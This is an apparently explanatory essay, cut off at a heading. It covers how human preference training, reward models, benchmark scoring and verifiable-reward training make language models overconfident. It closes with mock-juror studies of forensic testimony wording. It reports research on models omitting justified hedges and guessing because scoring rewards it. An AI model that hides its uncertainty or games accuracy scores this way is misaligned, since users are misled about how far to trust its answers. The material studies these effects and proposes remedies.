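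Even when a narrow majority of raters' choices go against hedging, the average score can still favour it. Suppose raters prefer the plain answer 55% of the time in nine out of ten kinds of pair. In the tenth kind, the plain answer contains an obvious and dangerous mistake, and 90% of raters prefer the hedged one. Plain answers still win slightly more than half of all comparisons, but the average gap in score favours hedging because the one lopsided result outweighs the nine narrow ones. Shapira and colleagues point out that rare but intense preferences can reverse the effect in this way.

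They also tested whether the reward gap predicts the effect of optimization. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then generated several new replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the selected reply more likely to agree with the user on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less likely to agree on the rest.

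This experiment was about agreement, and nobody has shown that its numbers apply to hedging. But it supports the direction of the prediction, and it means that optimization does not inherently favor confidence. If well-placed hedges scored higher, the same algorithm would make them more common.

### What raters choose

The 55% in the example is invented, and the real figure is hard to establish. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched for hedges and strengtheners in four preference datasets that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had used to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, a small but statistically significant difference. Since every comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, about 53% of the texts that contained a hedge were rejected.

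If that were a hedge's only effect, the reward gap would be about 0.12. With the example's $\beta$ of 0.1, a model that had hedged half the time would then hedge about 24% of the time, so even a bias this small could noticeably change a model's style.

The count can't show that the hedges caused the losses. People and models tend to hedge when they know less, so some of these texts may have lost because they were worse answers. The count could also understate raters' dislike of conspicuous hedges, because it may include hedges on minor points that no rater noticed. One of the four datasets is synthetic, so its labels may reveal little about human taste.

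In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence from seven datasets. They trained a network to find recurring differences between paired answers, without deciding in advance which features to look for. They then had a language model describe each difference and estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after controlling for length.

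In HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants, expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly lowered a response's win rate by 14 percentage points. In PRISM, where people discussed values and contentious subjects with chatbots, expressing uncertainty instead of answering lowered it by 10 points. On LMArena, a public site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, cautious and noncommittal framing lowered it by 21 points.

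Movva and colleagues compare how often a response wins when it has the feature with how often it wins when its rival has it. A 10-point difference therefore means a split of about 45 to 55, as in the example, and a 21-point difference means a split of about 40 to 60.

However, these features do not separate expressing doubt from failing to answer. A rater who rejects "I'm not sure, it depends on many things" may only want some information, and might be happy with a specific answer with a caveat. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, because correctness could otherwise dominate the results. Their figures therefore come mostly from opinion and advice, where it is often unclear how confident an answer should be. Like Zhou and colleagues, they measured correlations in existing data.

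Raters' preferences also varied between datasets. Reddit users, whose votes make up one of the datasets, favoured definitive answers by 8 points. PRISM raters disfavoured answers that asserted definitive opinions by 8 points, but they also disfavoured answers that expressed uncertainty instead of answering. They apparently wanted a substantive reply that didn't take sides. In the Community Alignment dataset, making a recommendation depend on the user's preferences and circumstances changed the win rate by only about 1 point. An assistant trained on a mixture of these datasets would receive conflicting signals about caution.

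*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* reports an older experiment that deliberately varied the wording of outputs. People preferred more assertive outputs, and assertiveness also distorted their reports of which outputs contained errors.

A rater who misjudges the errors in an assertive answer cannot reliably reward accuracy, even when trying to. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) offers preliminary evidence that RLHF increases a model's assertiveness more than its other qualities.

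None of these studies had people compare an answer with the same answer plus a hedge. The evidence that raters penalise hedges is therefore consistent but indirect, and the size of the penalty is uncertain.

### What reward models score

Reward models are easier to test, because a researcher can change a few words and hold everything else fixed. Zhou and colleagues tested the OpenAssistant reward model with questions about the capitals of various countries, pairing each question with only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Openings of plain statements scored 4.03 on average, openings that stressed certainty scored 0.82, and hedged openings scored -1.86.

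Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain statements and hedges would mean that raters choose the plain version more than 99% of the time, but hedged texts in the training data lost only about 53% of the time. The unfinished replies probably explain part of the discrepancy. Raters almost never see an answer that stops after "I think it's", so the reward model was scoring text unlike anything in its training data.

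In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) later tested the same reward model and four more recent ones on complete answers. They took questions from four collections, covering school mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and academic subjects, and began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a reward model that can do the task should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last.

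Overall, all five models favoured plain wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. Hedging a correct answer also reduced how often it beat a plain wrong one, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The ranges in the table cover the four collections.

| Reward model | Fall in accuracy when the correct answer is hedged | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong answer |
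|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 9.4 points | 27–39% | 32–46% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | 2–10% | 24–32% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 3–24% | 47–63% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 6–63% | 35–78% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 1–10% | 27–67% |

The newer models are no better in this respect. Skywork-Llama-8B led a prominent ranking of reward models at the time, yet on the mathematics questions it scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 27% of the time. The OpenAssistant model lost the least accuracy, but it was already poor at recognising correct answers, so its accuracy had less room to fall. Its preference for plain answers was also much milder than Zhou and colleagues' scores suggest. With complete answers, it scored the plain version of a correct answer above the hedged version in 49% to 79% of cases, depending on the questions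 and on whether it could recognise the correct answer.

Fein and colleagues then checked whether the penalty for hedging depended on whether the reward model could identify the right answer. A hedge might deserve a larger penalty when the model can do so than when it can't. Skywork-Llama-8B penalized hedges almost equally in both cases. On the mathematics questions, it scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version every time, including on questions where it had ranked the answers wrongly.

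AllenAI-Llama-8B was an exception on one collection, PlausibleQA, whose wrong answers are chosen to be believable. There it preferred the plain version of the correct answer 85% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, but only 24% when it hadn't. It also preferred hedged wrong answers to plain wrong ones 63% of the time. A reward model can therefore learn to favour hedging on questions whose answers it ranks incorrectly, though this one didn't on the other three collections.

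Confidence expressed as a number has a similar effect. Leng and colleagues added a random confidence score to answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, along with an instruction explaining the scale. When two copies of an answer differed only in their score, the reward models consistently favoured the one with the high score (7 to 10) over the one with the low score (0 to 3), whether the answer was good or bad. The models became noticeably worse at picking the better answer when it had a low score and the worse answer had a high one.

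The source of this preference is unclear. Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models rarely include answers with explicit confidence scores, so raters can't have taught the preference directly. The reward model may have generalised from raters' dislike of verbal hedges, or it may have learned to associate confidence with quality from the underlying language model's pretraining text. If the preference came from pretraining, collecting less biased comparisons would not be enough to remove it.

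### What trained models write

A biased score matters only if it changes the model that people use. Fein and colleagues did not test this by training language models with their reward models, but Leng and colleagues compared two language models before and after preference training. One was a Llama 3 model trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and the other was Tülu 2, trained with DPO. They asked each model common-sense questions and had it rate its confidence from 0 to 10. Both models' ratings were spread over the scale before preference training and were mostly high afterwards.

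A model that has become more accurate should also be more confident, so higher confidence ratings alone don't prove overconfidence. Leng and colleagues therefore ran PPO themselves on two families of models and tested them on six datasets. Ordinary PPO generally improved accuracy, but calibration error rose. The models' confidence ratings also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

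Leng and colleagues also came close to isolating the cause by running two versions of the training with the same prompts, including requests for a confidence rating, but different reward models. The version with an ordinary reward model had worse calibration than the one whose reward model they had retrained to favour high confidence only on better answers. This suggests that the reward model's bias contributes to the overconfidence, which isn't due to PPO alone.

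Zhou and colleagues studied confidence expressed in words rather than numbers. They compared base, instruction-tuned and RLHF versions of GPT-3. The base and instruction-tuned models used more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF model used more strengtheners than hedges. Llama 2's base and chat models differed in the same way, but the chat models had been through both instruction tuning and RLHF, so that comparison can't separate their effects.

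Instruction tuning could have contributed. Ulmer and colleagues counted expressions of confidence in four instruction-tuning datasets and found more strengtheners than hedges in three, although many of the expressions were ambiguous. The GPT-3 comparison is more specific evidence for the role of RLHF, but it involves a single family of OpenAI models from several years ago, and the versions may have differed in other ways.

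Findings differ on whether preference training makes stated confidence less well calibrated. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which models' numerical stated confidence became better calibrated after RLHF, while their internal probabilities became less well calibrated. Leng and colleagues found the opposite for stated confidence. The two studies used different models and prompts, and the reward signal may have differed too. The effect of preference training on calibration therefore probably depends on what the developer rewards, as we would expect from the formula.

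### A penalty on doubt

The evidence that raters disfavor hedges is stronger than the evidence that they favor bold language and that models learn to supply it. In Zhou and colleagues' datasets, strengtheners were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), and plain texts beat strengthened ones in direct comparisons. The OpenAssistant reward model also scored "I'm certain" well below a plain statement.

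The RLHF version of GPT-3 used more strengtheners than hedges, even though plain statements score better than either. The prompts may explain why. Zhou and colleagues asked the models to express their certainty, which discouraged plain statements, and strengtheners score better than hedges. When the researchers simply asked a question, the models they tested seldom used either.

Three studies leave open whether preference training rewards boldness or only penalises doubt. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found that people preferred assertive outputs, but assertive text usually contains less doubt, so people may have been reacting to that. Leng and colleagues' reward models scored identical answers higher with a high confidence rating than with a low one, but those comparisons can't show whether a high rating beats no rating at all. Fein and colleagues tested hedges against plain answers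 and did not test strengtheners.

The evidence therefore best supports the claim that preference training can penalise expressions of doubt, often without regard to whether the doubt is justified. A model trained this way can overclaim by leaving out a hedge, even if it never expresses certainty explicitly. Zhou and colleagues' participants relied on plain statements about as often as on statements that expressed certainty, so omitting the hedge can mislead people just as much.

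FBI hair examiners added invented probabilities and claims about their experience to their testimony, which a reviewer could find in a transcript and mark as errors. A missing hedge in a model's answer is harder to detect, because a plain answer looks the same whether the model had a 95% or a 55% chance of being right.

### When a hedge deserves a lower score

Some dislike of hedging is reasonable. Even Fein and colleagues' ideal ranking puts a plain correct answer above a hedged correct one, because the hedge makes the reader doubt something true. Ulmer and colleagues describe how people also hedge for reasons other than doubt, such as to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, or to avoid blame if they turn out to be wrong. A rater who sees "I might be mistaken, but" in front of every answer can fairly treat it as padding.

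A hedge is useful if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. The likelihood ratio that forensic examiners use can measure this. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and hedges on 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. A hedge is then three times as probable on a wrong answer as on a right one, so the likelihood ratio is 3. A user who sees a hedge can raise their estimate of the chance of an error from 40% to 67%, and a user who sees a plain answer can lower it to 25%. If the model hedges on every answer, the ratio is 1 and the hedges give the user no information about which answers are wrong.

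*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which the effect of hedges depended on their placement. When the researchers put hedges only on an AI system's wrong turns, people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. When the system's own uncertainty determined the placement, 13 of the 42 hedges were on correct turns. Acceptance fell by about 16 points on hedged wrong turns and by about 18 points on correct turns overall. The samples were small and neither change was statistically significant, but the estimates give no sign that these hedges helped people tell correct turns from wrong ones.

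Raters can't see any of this when they compare two answers. Unless they know which answer is right, they notice only that the hedge makes the answer longer and less direct.

Raters who checked every fact would do better, but they would not produce calibrated wording either. Suppose they prefer the plain version of a right answer 70% of the time, and the hedged version of a wrong answer 70% of the time. Each preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85, in opposite directions. On a question that the model gets right nine times in ten, plain answers earn 0.68 more reward on average. On one that it gets right three times in ten, hedged answers earn 0.34 more. Plain answers earn more whenever the model is right more than half the time, so these raters would still reward leaving the hedge out of the answer about the bridge, which the model gets right six times in ten.

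Developers can also tell raters to value justified doubt. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes instructions for scoring answers on honesty and expressions of uncertainty. Answers that are confident and entirely wrong get the lowest score. The highest score goes to answers that are correct and confident, and to those that contain minor errors but say precisely where they might be wrong. Under the instructions, an answer that expresses no uncertainty counts as confident, which fits how Zhou and colleagues' participants treated plain statements. But a rater must recognise errors to apply these instructions, and one who misses a mistake in a confident answer will give it the highest score.

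## Other pressures that make models overconfident

A model can become overconfident even without human raters. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring rewards guessing, as many school exams do, and helps explain why models still state falsehoods confidently.

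### Tests that reward guessing

If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess scores $p$ points on average and "I don't know" scores none, so guessing gives a higher average score however small $p$ is. The model gets the question about the bridge right six times in ten, so a guess there scores 0.6 points on average.

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting $L$ points for each wrong answer. A guess then earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average, which is above zero only if

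$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Suppose the test's designers want answering to pay only when the chance of being right exceeds a threshold $t$. They set $L/(1+L)$ equal to $t$, which gives

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty is 1 point at $t = 0.5$, 3 points at $t = 0.75$ (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at $t = 0.9$. With a penalty of 3, an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. The answer about the bridge loses 0.6 points on average, so the model should answer "I don't know" instead.

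Earlier versions of the SAT, an American college admissions test, also deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the penalty should appear in the question itself, so that a model can guess when the penalty is small and decline to answer when it is large.

Few benchmarks work this way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth uses a language model to grade replies out of ten, and under its instructions "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 while a reply with factual errors could score 5 or 6. Researchers who measure forensic error rates face a similar choice over how to score an inconclusive finding.

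The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. Accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, but subtracting one point for each wrong answer would give it about -56 points per 100 questions, against -5 for GPT-5-mini. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy in the first test came from declining to answer rather than from knowing less.

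Kalai and colleagues also tested a safeguard on four leading models of the time. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its average score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, algorithms and versions to release, so benchmarks can affect a model's behaviour even if they play no part in its training.

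The incentive follows from arithmetic, but its effect on real models is harder to establish. Vempala, a co-author of the original work, called it "entirely theoretical" in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The later experiments changed prompts and scoring but did not train a model under a different scoring rule. They also suggest that new instructions are not enough. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the prompt announced the equivalent of a 3-point or 9-point penalty, so they would have done better by never answering.

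The remedy also affects only whether a model answers, so with a threshold of 0.75, a model could state an answer that is 76% likely to be right as flatly as one that is 99% likely. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained leaves out hedged wording such as "I would guess".

### Training on checkable answers

In the newest stage of post-training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and typically awards 1 for a right one and 0 for anything else. Benchmarks use the same scoring, but in RLVR the score directly changes the model's parameters. If "I don't know" never earns a reward and a guess sometimes does, training makes the model abstain less often.

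Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can discourage abstention without discouraging hedges. A program that extracts only the final answer gives "I think it's 12" the same reward as "12", whereas a human rater may prefer the answer without the hedge.

It can also distort the model's internal probabilities. Suppose that on a certain type of question answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and nothing in the question helps the model tell which. If the model gives A with probability $q$, its expected reward is

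$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

which is highest when $q = 1$. A model that starts by giving A 60% of the time, in line with the true odds, is right on 52% of these questions. Training moves it towards giving A every time, which raises its accuracy to 60% but its internal probability for A to 100%. Accuracy has improved and calibration has got worse.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found a shift in this direction when they trained Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured by a version of the expected calibration error that counts only the bands where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model was already badly overconfident before RLVR, and the training made it somewhat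 more so.

Ma and colleagues trace the problem to a conflict between accuracy and calibration in models that are already overconfident. A model's more confident answers tend to be right more often, so making them more common raises both accuracy and average confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) likewise concludes that developers have to train for calibration separately. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one way to do this, which is to add a penalty for inaccurate stated confidence.

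### Preference training without raters

Preference training can also use an answer key instead of human judgment. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) did this with DPO on an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They trained one copy to prefer correct solutions to school mathematics problems over incorrect ones, and another to prefer correct verdicts on whether a given solution was right.

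Each model then solved new problems and checked its own answers. The original model flagged 67.8% of its wrong answers as wrong. The copy trained on solutions flagged 44.7%, and the copy trained on verdicts flagged 46.3%. The labels depended only on correctness, so raters' dislike of hedging can't explain the drop.

The percentages are based on only about 59, 47 and 41 wrong answers, so each could easily be off by more than 10 points. The copy trained on solutions also made fewer mistakes, and its remaining mistakes may have been harder to spot.

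The trained copies also raised fewer false alarms, so their self-checks were not worse in every respect. The original model flagged 13.4% of its right answers, compared with 10.2% for the copy trained on solutions and 4.3% for the one trained on verdicts. The original model was about 5 times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one. For the copy trained on verdicts, this likelihood ratio was about 11, so its flags were rarer but more informative. However, the trained copies' unflagged answers were less trustworthy, with about 9% and 10% of them wrong, compared with 7% for the original model.

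*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-4B to imitate correct answers left it well calibrated, while DPO and reinforcement learning on the same data made its calibration worse. The rejected answers in the DPO pairs were random wrong options or, for some tasks, blank, so again the labels did not reflect human preferences.

One possible reason is the loss function. In the earlier example, the reward gap between plain and hedged answers settled at 0.20 because raters split 55 to 45. If the correct answer wins every comparison, the gap never settles, because widening it always lowers the loss a little further. Training therefore keeps pushing the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers apart until the developer stops it.

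Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *The Alignment Paradox*. They also tested Tülu 3, the model from Lambert's example, at successive stages of its training. At each stage they asked it 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers to which it gave an average token probability of at least 95%. A well-calibrated model should be wrong on at most 5% of the answers it gives with that much confidence.

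| Stage | What training rewards | Wrong answers at 95% or more | Share of all answers at 95% or more that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Predicting text | 63 | 4% |
| After instruction tuning | Imitating good answers | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | Preferred answers | 621 | 12% |
| After RLVR | Answers that pass a check | 852 | 13% |

Huang and colleagues elsewhere give a count of 38 for the same base model, so the direction of these changes is more trustworthy than their size. The figures also describe token probabilities, which users don't see. But confident errors increased at all three steps after pretraining, and only one of them, DPO, trained the model on preferences.

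Instruction tuning increased confident errors in this study, but *Know When You're Wrong* found that similar training preserved calibration. The two studies used different data and models, so the effect of instruction tuning probably depends on which answers the model learns to imitate.

### Confidence words in pretraining text

Some overconfidence may come from pretraining, when a model learns where people write "certainly" and where they write "perhaps". Ulmer and colleagues found that the frequency of such words depends heavily on the type of text. A model could therefore learn to omit hedges when writing in the style of a reference work, whether or not it has learned the relevant facts. The finding concerns only variation between types of text, so it doesn't establish that pretraining text as a whole leans towards confidence.

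Pretraining tends to calibrate a model's internal probabilities. Kalai and colleagues explain that if the probabilities for plausible statements were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would improve the model's predictions of the training text, so training tends to remove the mismatch. Pretraining still leaves gaps in the model's knowledge. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, for example, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But the model isn't overconfident about a wrong birthday if it gives that birthday a low probability.

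In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the confidence of six base models in two ways. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the models gave to the answer letters had calibration errors of 0.04 to 0.10. When the researchers asked the models for a percentage for each option, the errors ranged from 0.17 to 0.52. These models' stated confidence was therefore poorly calibrated before any training on human preferences.

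That comparison exaggerates the difference. The probabilities of four answer letters can't add up to more than 100%, but a model that rates each option separately can give all four 80%. Base models also aren't trained to follow such requests, so some of the error may come from failing to do the task as asked.

### Components that inflate stated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the source of inflated confidence inside two small instruction-tuned models. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one and repeated the rating step. They focused on cases where the model's tendency towards high ratings then fell sharply, meaning that it had been more confident in its wrong answer than in the correct one. They then traced which connections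 inside the network accounted for the difference.

Removing 3,000 of the network's more than 500,000 connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the bias towards high numbers. The components responsible were mainly in the middle and later layers, and were largely the same across different sets of questions. They responded to the answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether it was right.

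Adjusting ten of these components also improved calibration. On questions about obscure facts, one model's calibration error fell from 0.492 to 0.111, and the other's from 0.570 to 0.018. But calibration error can be low even when the confidence scores are uninformative, as with the model that attaches "70%" to every answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, for which lower is better. When the second model's calibration error was lowest, its Brier score was 0.161. A gentler adjustment gave a higher calibration error (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146). The stronger adjustment had probably removed some useful differences between answers along with the excess confidence.

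Zhao and colleagues found similar components in a model with 7 billion parameters, but they did not examine the base version of any model, so it is unclear whether the components formed in pretraining or in a later stage. They suggest comparing models before and after each stage to find out when the components begin to inflate confidence.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence after training

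The early evidence on human feedback is mixed. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) compared the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues (2025) reprint its plots as evidence that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that later training can undo this. But according to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that the stated confidence of models trained on human feedback was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

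The two findings are compatible, because even a rough verbal estimate can be more accurate than the token probabilities if training distorts them badly enough. But Tian and colleagues' result is hard to explain by approval alone. Raters read a model's words and never see its token probabilities, so a bias in their judgments should harm the verbal estimates most directly.

Later studies have mostly confirmed the damage to token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared their six base models with the versions trained for chat. The average calibration error of the answer probabilities rose from about 0.06 to 0.22, although the chat versions were more accurate. Most of the increase remained when the researchers removed the chat formatting, so training was the main cause.

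Their results for stated confidence are the opposite of what Tian and colleagues found. In all six chat models, stated percentages were worse calibrated than token probabilities, with errors of 0.41 to 0.71 compared with 0.11 to 0.42. But the models had to rate every option, including the three wrong ones, rather than only the answer they had chosen. The two studies therefore don't settle which measure is better in general.

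Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models assigned higher confidence to an answer in their own turn of the conversation than to the same answer in the user's turn. The average difference was between 16 and 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked. This bias could come from preference training, but it could also come from instruction tuning, which trains models to imitate the assistant's turns.

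In models that write out their reasoning before answering, the measured effect of training on calibration also depends on when researchers measure confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) finds that imitation and reinforcement learning affect calibration differently before, during and after the reasoning. Measuring confidence only at the end can miss those differences.

### How much is due to approval

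Training on human approval is probably one of several causes of overconfidence, and no study has measured how much it contributes. The best evidence that it contributes is Leng and colleagues' comparison, in which training with an ordinary reward model produced worse calibration than training with a corrected one. Models can also become overconfident when training doesn't involve human approval, as the work on RLVR and on DPO with answer keys shows. Some of the overconfidence from ordinary preference training may therefore come from the algorithm rather than from what raters like.

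These causes probably contribute to different symptoms. Raters' preferences are the most plausible reason that models leave hedges out of ordinary prose, because a program that checks only the final answer would not penalise hedges. Accuracy scoring better explains why models so rarely decline to answer. Several kinds of training seem to inflate token probabilities, including some that involve no comparisons between answers.

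An experiment to separate these causes would start with several copies of one instruction-tuned model and train them with the same algorithm, prompts and number of steps. Only the preference labels would differ:

- The first copy would learn from raters' choices between ordinary answers.
- The second would learn from raters' choices after an editor had given both answers in each pair the same hedges.
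- The third would learn from an answer key.
- The fourth would learn from coin flips, to reveal any effect of the training procedure itself.

If raters' dislike of hedging is the main cause, the first copy should become much more overconfident than the second. If the algorithm is the main cause, the copy trained on the answer key should become about as overconfident as the first. Training two more models with RLVR, and giving only one of them partial credit for "I don't know", would test Kalai and colleagues' explanation.

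Researchers would need to measure hedges, stated percentages and token probabilities on the same questions, since training can affect each one differently. They would also need to account for differences in accuracy. Finally, they would need many more wrong answers than the 40 to 60 per model that Nikazad and Ramanujan had, because with so few, chance could hide a 10-point difference between two copies.

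## How jurors and users respond to confident and cautious wording

When judges restrict a forensic examiner's wording, they assume jurors will believe a cautious statement less than a confident one. Researchers can test this assumption by giving many people the same case and changing only the examiner's conclusion. They can't test it with trial transcripts, because each jury heard only one version of the evidence.

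### Softened firearms testimony

Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020), in *Mock Jurors’ Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*, gave 1,420 online participants a short criminal case. A masked man fires a shot into the floor of a convenience store during a failed robbery. Two days later the police stop the defendant's car and find a 9 mm handgun, and an examiner compares it with the bullet from the store. No other witness testifies. About 200 people read each of seven versions of the examiner's conclusion, then gave a verdict and estimated how likely it was that the defendant had fired the shot. Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models*, reprint the results:

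| Examiner's conclusion | Guilty verdicts | Average estimate that the defendant fired the shot |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive | 21% | 37.7% |
| The gun "cannot be excluded" | 39% | 58.8% |
| Markings "consistent with" the gun | 55% | 65.5% |
| Identified, "to a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty" | 55% | 67.9% |
| Identified, meaning "more likely than not" | 60% | 69.5% |
| Identified, with nothing added | 61% | 69.1% |
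| Identified, in Justice Department wording | 62% | 69.3% |

The last five wordings all report a match, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Only "cannot be excluded" significantly lowered the conviction rate, and even then the rate was nearly double that for an inconclusive result. But with 200 people per version, a gap of less than about 10 percentage points could easily go undetected, so softer wording may have had a modest effect.

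The most surprising result was for "more likely than not," a phrase some judges have ordered examiners to use. Taken literally, it means only that the chance the bullet came from the gun is over 50%, which is far too low to convict someone on the bullet alone. Yet 60% of the participants who read it voted guilty.

The phrase may have failed because of the sentence before it. In four of the five match versions, the examiner said "I identified the crime scene bullet as having been fired by the defendant's gun" before giving the qualification. The "consistent with" version omitted that sentence and still produced a conviction rate of 55%, but it included the statement that features such as calibre were "in complete agreement". The case may also have hidden some of the effect, because even a participant who fully accepted the match could wonder whether the defendant had owned the gun two days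 earlier. That doubt would limit how far any wording could raise the estimates.

Garrett, Scurich and Faigman (2025) tested "consistent with" again in *Ineffectiveness of the “Consistent with” Judicial Limitation on Forensic Firearm Identification Testimony*. In one experiment, 47.3% of participants voted guilty when the examiner identified the gun, 47.6% when the markings were "consistent with" it, and 32.7% when the examiner could not exclude it. Stetson University's *Words Count* (2025) quotes these figures from the opinion in *State v. Kimberley*, in which an Illinois judge had to decide what a firearms examiner could tell the jury. Partly because of these results, the judge barred the examiner's conclusion altogether instead of softening it. The prosecution could tell the jury only that the cartridge cases were all .40 calibre.

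These experiments covered only lay people deciding on a verdict. Prosecutors also read forensic reports when deciding whether to bring a case, and defence lawyers read them when advising clients on plea deals. Careful wording might affect their decisions more than it affects jurors' verdicts.

### Likelihood ratios and other numbers

Replacing a statement that fingerprints match with a number does not obviously help. *Project IMPL*, from CSAFE, a research centre for forensic statistics, summarises a 2018 experiment by Garrett and others in which some participants heard that the prints matched and others heard a probability statement. Conviction rates after the match statement did not differ significantly from those after either the strongest probability statement, which favoured the defendant as the source by a factor of 1,000,000, or the weakest, which did so by a factor of 10. Participants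 did think the defendant more likely to be guilty at 1,000,000 than at 10. But their estimates at 10 and 10,000 did not differ significantly, even though the evidence was a thousand times stronger at 10,000.

Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, reviewed 17 papers on presenting likelihood ratios to lay people. In many of the studies, people stated the odds before and after hearing the evidence. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an effective likelihood ratio, which is the weight the person gave the evidence. Someone whose odds move from 1:4 to 1:1 has used a ratio of 4, whatever number the expert stated.

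In nearly all of these studies, people gave the evidence much less weight than the expert's number justified. When the expert presented a likelihood ratio of one million, the median effective ratio was often below ten. If a juror starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the defendant is the source, a ratio of one million should raise those odds to 1,000 to 1. A juror who treats the ratio as ten ends at 1 to 100, still fairly sure that the defendant is not the source.

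Some discounting is sensible, because a likelihood ratio based only on how rare a feature is leaves out the chance that the laboratory made a mistake. *Juror comprehension of forensic expert testimony* (Eldridge, 2019) contrasts the probability of a coincidental match, often below 1 in 1,000,000, with the false-positive rate of 0.17% in a large study of fingerprint examiners. If a laboratory wrongly reported a match that often, the likelihood ratio for a reported match could be at most about 590 (1 divided by 0.0017), however rare the features were. A juror who allowed for this should reduce a likelihood ratio of one million to several hundred, but not to ten.

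The same arithmetic helps explain the firearms results. Participants who read the inconclusive version put the chance that the defendant fired the shot at 37.7%, or odds of about 0.6. After a flat identification, the figure was 69.1%, or odds of about 2.2. The effective ratio was therefore about 3.7 for the identification, compared with about 3.1 for "consistent with" and 2.4 for "cannot be excluded". These figures are rough because they come from averages and compare different groups, a method that Morrison and colleagues consider questionable. But they suggest that participants gave even a flat identification only modest weight, so softer wording could not reduce it much, and that they did not treat "consistent with" as near-proof.

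People may also sort numbers into "small" and "large". In one experiment that Morrison and colleagues review, participants gave more weight to a ratio of 450 than to one of 4.5, but no more to 495,000 than to 450. In another, ratios of 5 and 55 had about the same effect as each other, and so did 550, 5,500 and 550,000. Morrison and colleagues suggest a threshold between 100 and 450. The fingerprint experiment doesn't fully fit this explanation, because 10 and 10,000 are on opposite sides of the threshold but produced no significant difference.

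### When weak support backfires

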